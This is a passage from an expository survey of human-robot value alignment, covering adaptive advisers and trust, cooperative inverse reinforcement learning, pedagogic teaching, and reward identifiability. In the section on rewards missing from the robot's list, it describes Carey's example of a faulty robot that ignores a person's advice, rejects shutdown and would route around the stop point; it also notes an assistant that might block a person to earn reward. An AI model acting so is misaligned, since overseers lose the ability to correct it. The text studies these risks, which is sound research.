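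The change of prior therefore affected both where the learning started and which weights the fixed robots used. An experiment that separated these effects would compare an adaptive robot with a uniform prior to a fixed robot with weights taken from earlier participants. The researchers did not run this comparison within one group of students, but the two experiments together allow a rough version of it. Average trust was 0.73 for the fixed robot with weights from earlier participants and 0.65 for the adaptive robot with a uniform prior. Different students worked with each robot, so differences between the groups could easily explain the 0.08 gap. Still, students trusted a robot that learned nothing about its teammate at least roughly as much as one that learned throughout the mission, which suggests that having good weights mattered more than where they came from.

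The task may also have made good weights unusually easy to find. With the simulation's penalties, a robot with a health weight of 0.6 prefers to use the armoured robot when the threat chance is above 0.67, and one with a weight of 0.85 prefers to use it above 0.18. The drone's reports in the simulations clustered around 0.1 and 0.9, so few fell between these thresholds, and the two weights would lead to the same advice at nearly every site. A robot with a weight of 0.5 would never prefer to use the armoured robot.

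If the missions with students had similar settings, the informed prior only had to be roughly right, and an adaptive robot that started from 0.5 only had to raise its estimate to about 0.6 to give most students the advice they wanted. In a task with more reports near the middle, a shared default would suit fewer people, and the robot would have to estimate each person's weight more precisely.

The choice of participants matters for the same reason. The informed prior came from the same student population as the participants who later worked with the robots. Bhat and colleagues point out that this group was fairly homogeneous and that such an accurate prior would be harder to build for a more varied population. Even in the experiment with the informed prior, a student with a health weight of 0.3 might have benefited greatly from an adaptive robot, but a few such students would barely change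 the average.

### Why performance stayed the same

Bhat and colleagues suggest in the book chapter that the students usually had enough information to decide for themselves. The students saw the drone's report and the average search times, and they made very similar choices whichever robot advised them. The adaptive learner then got more agreement because its advice moved towards what the students were going to do anyway.

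The scoring formula can be used to check this. If full health is 100 points, an injury takes away 5%. A deployment takes 15 seconds out of 25 minutes, or 1% of the time. For a student with a stated weight of 0.7 on health, sending the armoured robot into a building with a gunman saves 3.5 points and loses 0.3, a gain of 3.2. The students agreed with the adaptive learner at about seven more sites than with the non-learner. If its advice had led them to protect the soldier from a gunman at seven more sites, their scores would have risen by about 22 points, almost four times the difference in the experiment. So most of the extra agreement probably didn't come from students making safer choices.

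This explanation is hard to reconcile with the robot's trust-behaviour model. Under that model, students with a trust of 0.42 should have followed at least 42% of the non-learner's advice outright, so bad advice would have changed many of their choices. If the students were deciding for themselves, the two learners inferred too little from the students' decisions to accept advice.

A student who has already decided to send the armoured robot, and then hears the adviser recommend it, has a reason to give the adviser a high trust rating even though the advice made no difference. To improve performance, the adviser would need to know something useful that the student doesn't. It did have extra information about where the threats were, but this may have added little to the drone's report.

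### Robots that learn several weights at once

Yuan, Gao and colleagues tested a harder learning problem with 135 students in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (2022). Each participant commanded three robot scouts that had to cross an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles. The scouts could save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore tiles or collect gold. The researchers gave each participant percentage weights for these four goals and hid them from the scouts, which started by assuming 25% for each. In every round, each scout proposed a route, and the participant accepted or rejected it.

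The scouts make two kinds of inference from the replies. The first uses the noisy-rational formula, treating the plans that include a proposal as one option and the plans that leave it out as the other.

The second conclusion relies on the person's wish to teach. With three proposals, there are eight possible combinations of replies. The scouts assume that the person prefers the combination that would bring the scouts' estimate closest to the true weights:

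$$P(m)\propto\exp\!\big(-\beta\,\|\hat w+\eta\, g(m)-w^*\|^2\big).$$

Here $\beta$ is a rationality coefficient, $m$ is the combination, $\hat w$ is the scouts' current estimate, $\eta\,g(m)$ is the change the replies would make to that estimate, and $w^*$ is the true set of weights. Suppose $\beta$ is 10 and there are only two possible combinations. The first would leave the estimate 0.3 away from $w^*$, and the second would leave it 0.5 away. The person would choose the first 83% of the time. The scouts don't know $w^*$, so they substitute the estimate from the first kind of conclusion and then adjust that estimate again.

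The scouts used the same learning algorithm with all participants but communicated differently with three groups of 45. With one group they only proposed routes, with another they added a sentence about each route's main benefit, and with the third they also explained its costs and their current estimate of the weights. Yuan and colleagues measured how well the scouts ranked the four goals, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and around 0 for a random one. The correlation was about 0.2 with proposals only, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones. If no goals are tied, a correlation of 0.5 means that the scouts ordered three quarters of the pairs of goals correctly.

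The groups began to differ within the first quarter of the game, so the scouts learned something useful from only a few rounds of replies. They would have learned less from people who didn't understand what the scouts were trying to do. Participants who saw only proposals were no better at guessing the scouts' weights at the end of the game than at the beginning (p = 0.776). Similarly, the Michigan students' robots gave advice without explaining the weights it was based on. This could be one reason an adaptive robot seems unpredictable.

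More accurate estimates did not lead to more trust. Participants rated how confident they were in the scouts and how likely the scouts were to cause harm, and the three groups' ratings did not differ significantly. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people had little reason to distrust scouts that always reached their destination. Another possible reason is that the researchers set the weights, so a scout that ranked the goals badly was failing at an assigned task rather than ignoring the participant's own priorities.

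Of the 167 students in the original sample, the researchers excluded 19 who failed attention checks and 13 whose results were statistical outliers. The differences are large enough that these exclusions are unlikely to have created them. A more important limit is that every group worked with scouts that learned and acted on what they learned, so the study can't show whether this was better than keeping the initial weights. Yuan and colleagues leave the effect on task performance to future work.

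Zhao and colleagues' work on clearing objects from a shared workspace has the same gap. They compared their Bayesian Learner, and a version that seeks informative moves, with two other learning robots. One used maximum-entropy IRL to estimate a single reward function for the whole team, and the other expected its partner to choose actions that would teach it. The simulations ran six rounds of clearing for each of 100 random sets of preferences. Seeking information lowered reward in the early rounds and did not significantly improve later results.

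Zhao and colleagues then ran a pilot with five people, each of whom worked with all four robots for three rounds. In the last round, teams with the information-seeking version earned on average 86% of the best possible reward, compared with 72% for the basic Bayesian Learner, 62% for maximum-entropy IRL and 48% for the robot that expected teaching. The researchers did no statistical tests because the sample was small. The ranking suggests that people doing a shared task don't act much like teachers, but a single unusual participant could change it, and the pilot had no fixed robot for comparison.

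### Cars that adapt to their passengers

Driving is a closer parallel to the Michigan experiments, because a passenger may want a faster or more cautious ride than the car's default. According to Bhat and colleagues' 2024 chapter, *Toward Adaptive Driving Styles for Automated Driving with Users' Trust and Preferences* (Natarajan, Akash and Misu, 2022) found that people trusted automated cars more when the cars kept adapting to their changing preferences. In *User-Driven Adaptation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested a system that adjusts the car's priorities when users complain about what it does. This improved satisfaction among the 20 participants, which is related to trust but not the same.

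However, even a car that perfectly learns the weights behind a person's driving may not give them the ride they prefer. In the simulator study *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018), participants first drove through several scenarios themselves. At a later session, they rode in a car that used their own style, a more defensive one, a more aggressive one and another participant's, without knowing which was which. They tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own, but believed that the style they had picked was theirs.

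*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), another simulator study, also found that only some drivers prefer a car that drives as they do. Most preferred a passive style that adjusts to oncoming traffic. In *The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust on Trust*, both careful and aggressive drivers trusted a careful car more than an aggressive one, so a careful default was the better choice for both groups. Still, aggressive drivers trusted the aggressive car more than careful drivers did.

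These results fit the Michigan experiment with the informed prior. When most people want roughly the same cautious behaviour, a designer can get much of the benefit by building it in from the start. Learning each person's weights helps more when people want different things.

Trust may also change what people want. In *Driving Aggressively or Conservatively?*, Lee, Dong and colleagues found that participants with higher trust in automated vehicles favoured more aggressive driving and took over control less often. If the trust came first, a car that earns trust by driving cautiously may shift its passenger's preferences towards more aggressive driving. It would then have to keep learning, because a car with fixed weights would slowly become too cautious for the passenger, even if those weights were right at the start.

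### Does similarity itself produce trust?

The Michigan results might reflect a more general tendency for people to trust agents that seem to share their values. Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman tested this in *More Similar Values, More Trust?* (2021) by having 89 participants team up with five agents. Participants had more trust in the agents whose values they rated as more similar to their own.

This finding agrees with the results from the uniform prior, but it is weaker evidence about cause. The same people rated both similarity and trust, so someone who liked an agent for another reason may have rated it highly on both. The Michigan researchers controlled which strategy each robot used, so participants' choice of which robot to like can't explain the differences between the robots' average ratings.

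How much people trust an agent can also differ from how much they follow its advice. *How does value similarity affect human reliance* (2023) studied people who made ethical decisions with recommendations from an artificial adviser. Overall, an adviser with dissimilar values had a larger effect on their decisions than one with similar values. But when people disagreed with the adviser, they were more likely to change their minds if its values were similar to theirs.

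The two findings are compatible, because a dissimilar adviser disagrees more often and has more chances to change a decision. Suppose it disagrees with a person on 20 of 40 decisions and persuades them 30% of the time, changing six decisions. A similar adviser that disagrees on only five decisions and persuades the person half the time changes two or three. Researchers who only count agreements, as in the search mission, can't separate persuasion from prior agreement unless they know what each student would have done without advice.

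Research from 2025 and 2026 is broadly consistent with a link between similar values and trust, but it adds little direct evidence about robots that adapt. *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025) found that language-model agents gave each other higher trust scores when their values were more alike. No people took part, so the agents may have just reproduced an association from their training text. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the wider field, concludes that researchers still have a poor understanding of how continuing interaction between people and autonomous agents affects alignment.

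*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) found only 20 studies from 2020 to 2025, out of 199 records, in which real participants' feedback trained a robot and the researchers measured effects on both the person and the robot. One of the 20 measured trust, and half were pilots with fewer than 25 participants. The paper also reports a virtual-reality experiment comparing ways of collecting feedback about safety. People's feedback reflected how safe they felt more accurately when they chose when to give it than when the system asked for it. The experiment didn't compare adaptive robots with fixed ones.

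A more direct measure of alignment may help future experiments. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a questionnaire that measures how much people think an AI system shares their values. The researchers tested its questions on 601 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, using six scenarios that included an autonomous car, a household robot and a medical robot that enforces health goals against its user's will. Such a questionnaire could show whether people in the search mission notice that the adaptive robot has come to share their priorities, or just find fewer reasons to disagree with it.

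## Does giving both partners the same reward function solve the problem?

The adaptive learner in the search mission acts on whatever health weight it infers, but it doesn't model the searcher as wanting to help it learn. Cooperative IRL adds that wish by giving both the person and the robot the person's reward. The robot then benefits from learning what the person values, and the person benefits from showing the robot. This works well in simulation, but less well when people don't teach, have no settled weights to teach, or have weights that aren't on the robot's list of possibilities.

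### The rules of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game with these parts:

- a set of states $S$, which both players can see
- a set of actions for the person, $A^H$, and one for the robot, $A^R$
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions
- a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters, with the true one, $\theta$, visible only to the person
- a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which gives both players the same amount
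- a starting distribution over states and parameters, which both players know, and a discount factor.

At each step, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The robot learns about $\theta$ from the person's actions, not from its own score. A solution is a pair of policies. The person's policy can depend on $\theta$, but the robot's can depend only on what it has observed.

In the search mission, $\theta$ would be the person's health weight. If that weight is 0.8, risky advice gives both the robot and the person a low reward, even while the robot's estimate of the weight is still 0.5. The robot therefore has a reason to learn the weight, unlike the non-learner, whose weight is fixed.

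### Why a person would teach

Ordinary IRL assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show with a small example that acting this way is not always the person's best policy.

A person and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple is worth $1-\theta$. The person first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. It starts with a uniform prior over $\theta$ and assumes the person simply makes the most valuable items.

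Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples.

| The person makes | Value | The robot concludes | The robot makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | $\theta$ is below 0.5, on average 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | $\theta$ is 0.5 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Working alone, the person should make two staples. With the robot watching, the person should make one of each, which gives up 0.02 in reward now but gains 4.1 later. Making one of each is the best choice for any $\theta$ between about 0.446 and 0.554. The robot then concludes that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5, which is slightly wrong but leads to the right action. If the robot takes into account that the person is teaching, it infers only that $\theta$ is in that range, and it still makes 50 of each.

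The searcher could do something similar. Someone with a health weight of 0.7 should go in unprotected when the chance of a threat is 0.40, just below their threshold of 0.43. Sending the armoured robot instead would lose them 0.2 points under the simulation's penalties. But it would also show the adviser that the searcher is cautious, and better advice at later sites could easily make up for the loss.

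Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task, with a robot that used maximum-entropy IRL and 500 random sets of reward weights. A demonstrator acting alone went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teaching demonstrator also visited other rewarding places, which helped the robot estimate the weights more accurately and earn more reward. Teaching worked best when the robot used a moderate rationality coefficient, because a robot that models the demonstrator as random learns nothing from a demonstration, while one that models the demonstrator as perfect can't distinguish between the many reward functions that make the same path optimal.

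### Computing the two policies

Each player's best policy depends on the other's, which makes the game hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce it to a partially observable Markov decision process, a problem with a single decision-maker who can't see part of the state. The decision-maker keeps a probability distribution over the hidden part, called a belief, and updates it after each observation.

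Here the decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except $\theta$. At each step, the coordinator chooses the robot's action and gives the person a rule specifying an action for each possible $\theta$. The person follows the rule for their own $\theta$, and the coordinator updates the belief about $\theta$. Because $\theta$ is the only hidden information, the robot needs only the current state and its belief about $\theta$, not the history of the game.

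The difficulty is the number of rules. The coordinator has $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}\,|A^R|$ options at each step, where the bars denote the size of a set. In the search mission, the person and the adviser have two actions each, so the coordinator has 64 options per site with five candidate health weights and about two million with twenty.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid searching through the rules. Suppose the robot has a plan $\sigma$, which consists of an action $a^R$ now and a further plan $v(a^H)$ for each thing the person might do next. The person knows $\theta$, so the value $Q$ of each of their actions under this plan follows directly, and so does their choice. The value of the plan is

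$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta) = R(s;\theta) + \gamma \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid Q) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s',\theta),$$

where $T$ is the probability of the next state and $\pi_H$ is the probability that the person chooses $a^H$. A perfectly rational person always takes the action with the highest $Q$, but the formula also works for noisy-rational choice. The coordinator's options shrink to the robot's own actions, which in the search mission means two per site however many weights are possible.

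Malik and colleagues timed the older and new methods on a cooking game. The person and the robot each add one ingredient or nothing per turn, and both score 1 if they complete the recipe, which only the person knows. With two ingredients and three possible recipes, the older method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. The older method ran out of memory with four or more recipes, while the new one solved the six-recipe game in 0.31 seconds.

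### Teaching, and expecting lessons

Solutions to the cooking game contain signals that nobody programmed. In one version, the person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. They add tomatoes if they want soup and do nothing for a turn if they want a sandwich. Waiting would waste a turn if the person were working alone, but the robot can reason that a person who wanted soup would have added tomatoes, so it makes the sandwich. Malik and colleagues found that these solutions always produced the right dish, whereas ordinary IRL failed up to half the time.

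Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, had already built a solution around this kind of exchange, using models from research on human teaching. The person is pedagogic, which means that they consider what the robot will learn from each action. The robot is pragmatic: it interprets actions as coming from someone who considers this. If $b$ is the robot's belief, the person's choices and the robot's update are

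$$\pi_H(a^H\mid s,b,a^R;\theta)\propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,b,a^H,a^R;\theta)\big), \qquad b'(\theta)\propto \pi_H(a^H\mid s,b,a^R;\theta)\,b(\theta),$$

where $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient. This looks like Bayesian IRL with noisy-rational choice, but $Q$ now includes the benefit of a better-informed robot. That benefit depends on how the robot updates its belief, which depends on how the person chooses, which depends on $Q$. The algorithm therefore looks for a fixed point, a pair of habits that are consistent with each other.

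Fisac and colleagues compared this solution with ordinary IRL in a simulated kitchen with four possible recipes. The figures are the chances of cooking the right recipe.

| Rationality coefficient | Ordinary IRL | Pedagogic person and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

At a coefficient of 1, the person's errors drown out most of the signal and teaching helps little.

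The meaning of a signal depends on the game. In another example from Fisac and colleagues, the choice is between soup and salad, and the robot can infer from the person's waiting that they want soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added spinach. Some games have more than one consistent set of meanings. If a person can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object, the partners can either match the colours or swap them, as long as both follow the same convention. Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on the more obvious convention, but leave open how a robot should work out which one that is.

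### When the person can't see what the robot believes

To teach well, a person has to know what the robot currently gets wrong. Fisac and colleagues assume that the person can calculate or infer the robot's belief. Li and colleagues drop this assumption and have a simulated person estimate the belief using 100 guesses, called particles. After each robot action, the simulated person gives more weight to the guesses that best fit that action, then uses the updated guesses to choose what to teach.

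In simulated cooking and navigation tasks, the robot ended up more confident in the person's true preference than under three other methods. Its advantage in reward was clearest in the larger cooking tasks, with 8 or 10 possible recipes.

The experiment also varied how rational the person was. At a rationality coefficient of 0.5, the person's estimate of the robot's belief never settled. At 1, the estimate took about 260 steps to match the robot's actual belief. At 10, it took about 80, which is still twice the number of sites in a Michigan search mission. But the robot learned the true preference better at 5 than at 10. Li and colleagues suggest this is because a highly rational person produces fewer teaching actions.

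The method relaxes the assumption only on the person's side. When the robot plans and updates its belief, it still assumes the person knows that belief, and uses it in place of the person's estimate. The simulated people tracked the robot's belief with the proposed method, but a designer can choose only the robot's algorithm, so the results don't show whether real people can track that belief.

### A game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals

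The cooking games have a handful of goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach up to the video game Minecraft, where a person builds a house from blocks and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, which allows more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. Both partners gain 1 point when either one correctly places or removes a block, and both lose 1 point when either does so incorrectly.

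They fixed a model of the person and trained the assistant to respond to it as well as possible, rather than looking for a pair of policies that fit each other. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses about the house were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing.

Laidlaw and colleagues' own algorithm separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program for Go and chess, uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions before choosing one.

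To make PPO's task easier, the researchers also tried replacing the common payoff with a reward for only the assistant's own blocks. This helped slightly, but they warn that it could be dangerous because the assistant may earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

The best model of the person combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 building sessions. With this simulated person, the assistant built 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert's help built about 3% and saved the person about four actions.

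Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistants with real people. Each participant built the same house once for practice and then four more times, alone or with one of three assistants. Participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed the other wrong ones itself.

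This is the best evidence so far that a robot can benefit from uncertainty about a shared reward in a large task. It is weaker evidence for the theory of teaching, because the training used a fixed model of the person and did not solve for how the two partners reason about each other. The model may still include some teaching behavior, since people were building with a human helper in half of the recorded sessions.

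### Settling the goal in a single turn

Teaching can also determine whether a person can correct the robot at all. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study a robot and a person who take turns adding blocks to a structure. The structure starts as a stack of two blocks, and each partner adds one block. The person wants either the "side" shape, with both new blocks beside the stack, or the "mixed" shape, with one beside it and one on top.

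Suppose the robot starts with a 20% belief in the side shape and the person does want it. The person places a block beside the stack. A robot using ordinary IRL reasons that someone who wants the side shape would always do this, and someone who wants the mixed shape would do it half the time. If $b$ is its starting belief in the side shape, its new belief is at most

$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b},$$

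which is 33% here. The robot still thinks the mixed shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top. If the person had placed their own block on top, the robot would have completed the mixed shape by putting one beside the stack. Whenever the starting belief is below one third, the person can do nothing on this turn to get the shape they want, however rational the robot thinks they are.

A pragmatic robot also considers how the person would signal their goal. Someone who wants the mixed shape should place their block on top, because that makes clear to the robot what comes next. They lose no reward by doing so, since the mixed shape is equally good whichever block comes first. The robot therefore concludes that someone who places a block beside the stack wants the side shape.

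Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies when every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. Their algorithm checks both conditions, and its running time grows linearly with the number of goals and actions.

The proof applies in the limit where both partners are perfectly rational. If the robot instead reasons about a moderately noisy version of itself, the same equations give a rise in the belief in the side shape from 20% to 71% when the person's rationality coefficient is 5. When the coefficient is 1, the belief reaches only 31%, and the pragmatic robot also builds the wrong shape. The search mission doesn't meet the first condition, because a searcher who can only accept or reject advice can signal at most two health weights at one site.

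### If people don't teach

A pragmatic robot may see a message in an action that wasn't meant to convey one. In the block example, a person who wants the mixed shape and isn't thinking about the robot places their block beside the stack half the time. When they do, the robot confidently finishes the wrong shape.

If 20% of people want the side shape, the ordinary robot gets the shape right for the other 80%. The pragmatic robot succeeds every time with people who teach, but only 60% of the time with people who don't, so it does better overall only if more than half of people teach.

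Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to this concern that pragmatic robots respond more strongly to what people do, which gives people more control even if the robot's model of them is inaccurate. The example supports this, since anyone who learns the convention can get either shape from the pragmatic robot, while the ordinary robot never builds the side shape. But until people learn the convention, the ordinary robot may make fewer mistakes.

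Wrongly expecting to be taught did less harm in Malik and colleagues' simulations. With rational people who didn't teach, a robot that expected teaching made the right recipe 74% of the time, and one that didn't expect it 70%. With noisy people who didn't teach, the figures were 41% and 48%. Whether the person taught mattered much more than whether the robot expected it. When people taught, the pairs succeeded more than 90% of the time on average, even if the teaching was noisy.

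The evidence from real people is thin and mixed. Malik and colleagues ran a pilot in which 12 people cooked with both kinds of robot. Overall success was only marginally higher with the robot that expected teaching (p = 0.08), but it was significantly higher in the hardest version, with five recipes. Ten of the 12 preferred that robot. However, the researchers had told them which robot was a "student" that expected lessons and which was an "observer", and people may teach more readily when they know that the robot is trying to find out what they want. Many participants described behaving the same way with both robots, and one said she always tried to rule out the wrong recipes quickly. In Zhao and colleagues' even smaller pilot of object clearing, the robot that expected teaching did worst of four.

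Another approach is to plan for a partner who falls short of the best policy. According to Li and colleagues, *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) treats the collaboration as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a policy and the other responds to it, and extends Bayesian IRL to approximate the best responses when the human partner is suboptimal. In such a game, the two partners don't have to arrive at a teaching convention at the same time.

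### If the person doesn't know their own reward

The game depends on the person seeing $\theta$. In the experiments, participants see it because the researchers give them a recipe or a house to make. But a searcher may never have considered how many seconds a point of health is worth, and may form a view only after a few injuries.

Noisy-rational choice describes mistakes by someone who knows their reward weights, so it doesn't cover someone who is still working them out. That person's early choices may be consistent but misleading, and a pragmatic robot would treat them as deliberate signals. Dropping the assumption that the person knows their weights would also make the game harder to solve, because Malik and colleagues' shortcut works only when the person has all the information needed to value each action.

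### If the true reward isn't on the list

The robot can learn only a reward function that it considers possible. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a single wrong sign is enough to keep a shared reward function from solving the problem.

A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2-52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The person knows $\theta$ and recommends an action. A correctly programmed robot learns $\theta$ from the recommendation and chooses well. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. With that error, the robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, which is better than 1 either way, so it ignores the recommendation.

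The error and the bad value of $\theta$ occur together 5% of the time and lose 50 points when they do, for an average loss of 2.5. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the expected total is about −1. An instruction to shut down doesn't help, because the faulty robot also expects to lose by obeying it. More evidence doesn't help either, because the robot can become certain of $\theta$ and still have the wrong reward.

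Carey next considers a robot with a fixed rule to stop whenever the person tells it to. This raises the expected total to 0.9, unless the robot can find a route that avoids the point where the person can stop it. The faulty robot would take that route because it expects no benefit from being corrected.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' results about robots that accept correction still hold when the robot's prior and reward formula are right. Carey objects that a shutdown button is meant for cases when they are wrong. A designer could try to make the robot uncertain about everything that might matter, but Carey argues that the calculations would be intractable. He would prefer a shutdown mechanism that depends only on one small, carefully checked piece of code. The objection also applies to Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's guarantee, under which a person can convey any goal on the robot's list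 but no others.

### If each partner has goals of its own

Economists study a similar problem, in which an employer has to design incentives for an employee who has their own desires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a robot, unlike an employee, has no prior desires, so its goals differ from the person's only because nobody could write down the person's reward function and program it in.

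That argument fits a household robot with one owner better than it fits the search mission, where the robot's weights may represent the interests of someone other than the searcher. For example, the service that sends the searcher out may need the town cleared by nightfall. If the designer makes the searcher's reward the robot's payoff, that decides the conflict between the searcher and the service in the searcher's favour but doesn't remove it.

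A common payoff can include separate interests if someone decides how to combine them, as Zhao and colleagues did by adding each partner's individual reward to the task reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest a similar extension, in which a robot serves several people with competing objectives. But two drivers negotiating a merge haven't agreed on how to combine their interests, so a common payoff doesn't describe them.

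## When do choices fail to reveal the weights?

Several reward functions may produce exactly the same choices. The person's reward function is then not identifiable, even if the robot has unlimited observations and a perfectly accurate model of how the person chooses. If the model is inaccurate, or misspecified, the robot may become confident in the wrong reward function, and collecting more of the same data will not fix this.

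### Rewards that produce the same choices

With the penalties of 10 that Bhat and colleagues used in their simulation, the probability that a searcher sends the armoured robot without advice simplifies to

$$P(\text{send}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-10\kappa\,(w(1+p)-1)\big)},$$

where $w$ is the health weight, $p$ the chance of a threat and $\kappa$ the rationality coefficient. Doubling both penalties and halving $\kappa$ changes nothing. The searcher's choices therefore can't show whether they care twice as much about everything or just pick the better option more reliably.

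A robot that doesn't know $\kappa$ can also get the health weight wrong if all the sites are alike. Suppose a searcher sends the armoured robot 77% of the time when the threat chance is 0.6. Every row of this table fits that behaviour.

| Rationality coefficient | Health weight | Predicted chance of sending it when the threat chance is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 51% |
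| 1 | 0.70 | 29% |
| 2 | 0.66 | 6% |

The last column shows that a few visits to safer buildings would let the robot work out both numbers, because it would then have enough visits at each of two different threat chances.

Another ambiguity arises when one action leads to the next. Suppose a searcher walks from the town square to a bridge and on to the town hall, where they gain 10 points and the trip ends. Their discount factor is 0.9. A second reward function also gives 90 points for stepping onto the bridge and subtracts 100 for stepping off it. The penalty comes one step later, so at the start of the trip it counts as 90 and cancels the bonus. Under both reward functions, walking to the hall is worth 9 points and pacing between the square and the bridge is worth nothing.

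This change to the reward is called potential-based shaping. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to every state, here 100 for the bridge and 0 elsewhere, and adjusts the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The two reward functions no longer lead to the same behavior if the discount factor changes. At 0.8, the original makes walking to the hall worth 8 points and pacing worth 0. The shaped version makes walking worth 18 and pacing about 28, so a robot that planned with it would pace back and forth forever.

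Choices can also fail to reveal the weights when outcomes depend on chance. If a gunman is inside half the time, a person's choices depend only on the average reward for going in unprotected. A penalty of 10 for getting hurt gives an average of −5, and so does a reward of 90 for getting hurt combined with a penalty of 100 for coming out unharmed. But if the gunman is inside 60% of the time, the averages become −6 and +14, and the second reward function favors going in unprotected. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this kind of change to the reward function S′-redistribution, because it moves reward between the possible next states without changing the average.

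The search mission avoids both ambiguities by allowing only two features, health lost and time lost. No health weight gives a bonus for standing on a bridge or getting shot, so the designer has ruled out those rewards in advance. This is reasonable as long as the true reward isn't among those ruled out.

### What unlimited data can determine

Skalse and colleagues work out exactly which reward functions remain possible when a robot knows a person's whole policy. If the person is noisy-rational, these functions differ only by shaping and redistribution. They all rank every possible policy in the same order, so any of them is usually good enough for a robot that stays in the same environment.

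A perfectly rational person's choices reveal less about their weights than a noisy person's, because how often a noisy person makes mistakes depends on how much better one option is than the other. The rational person's policy shows which actions are best but, except in the simplest tasks, doesn't determine how the other policies rank. For example, if a perfectly rational searcher always sends the armoured robot at a threat chance of 0.6, the robot learns only that their health weight is above 0.625. If a noisy searcher with a known rationality coefficient of 1 sends it 77% of the time, the robot can infer a weight of 0.7.

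The same is true when people compare short clips of behaviour instead of acting themselves. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons can determine the reward of every possible step, while error-free comparisons reveal only how the clips rank. They warn that this result depends heavily on the exact shape of the noise and on having unlimited data, so a robot that learns from people's errors needs a good model of those errors.

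Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the remaining ambiguity with a formula. They assume a version of noisy-rational choice for tasks with many steps, and they take the rationality coefficient, the discount factor and the transition probabilities $T$ as known. For any policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability, and for any function $v$ that assigns a value to each state, there is exactly one reward function that produces both:

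$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\kappa}\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

The policy does not constrain $v$, so the robot can choose any values for it. Counting the unknowns shows the same freedom. In a town with 10 places and 4 actions in each, the reward function has 40 numbers. The action probabilities in each place must add up to 1, so the policy provides only 30 independent numbers, which leaves 10 degrees of freedom in the reward function.

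From a person's choices in one environment, the robot can't separate the reward for an action now from the value of where it leads. Cao and colleagues prove that if the robot also watches the person in a second environment, where the reward function is the same but the transition probabilities or the discount factor differ enough, the choices determine the reward up to a constant, which has no effect on behaviour.

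In the bridge example, suppose the robot attaches the 90 points to taking the north road, and a flood then diverts the road so that it leads back to the square. The shaped reward function predicts that the searcher will keep taking the road to collect 90 points each time, while the original function predicts that they will stop. Observing the searcher's choice once after the flood would help distinguish the two functions.

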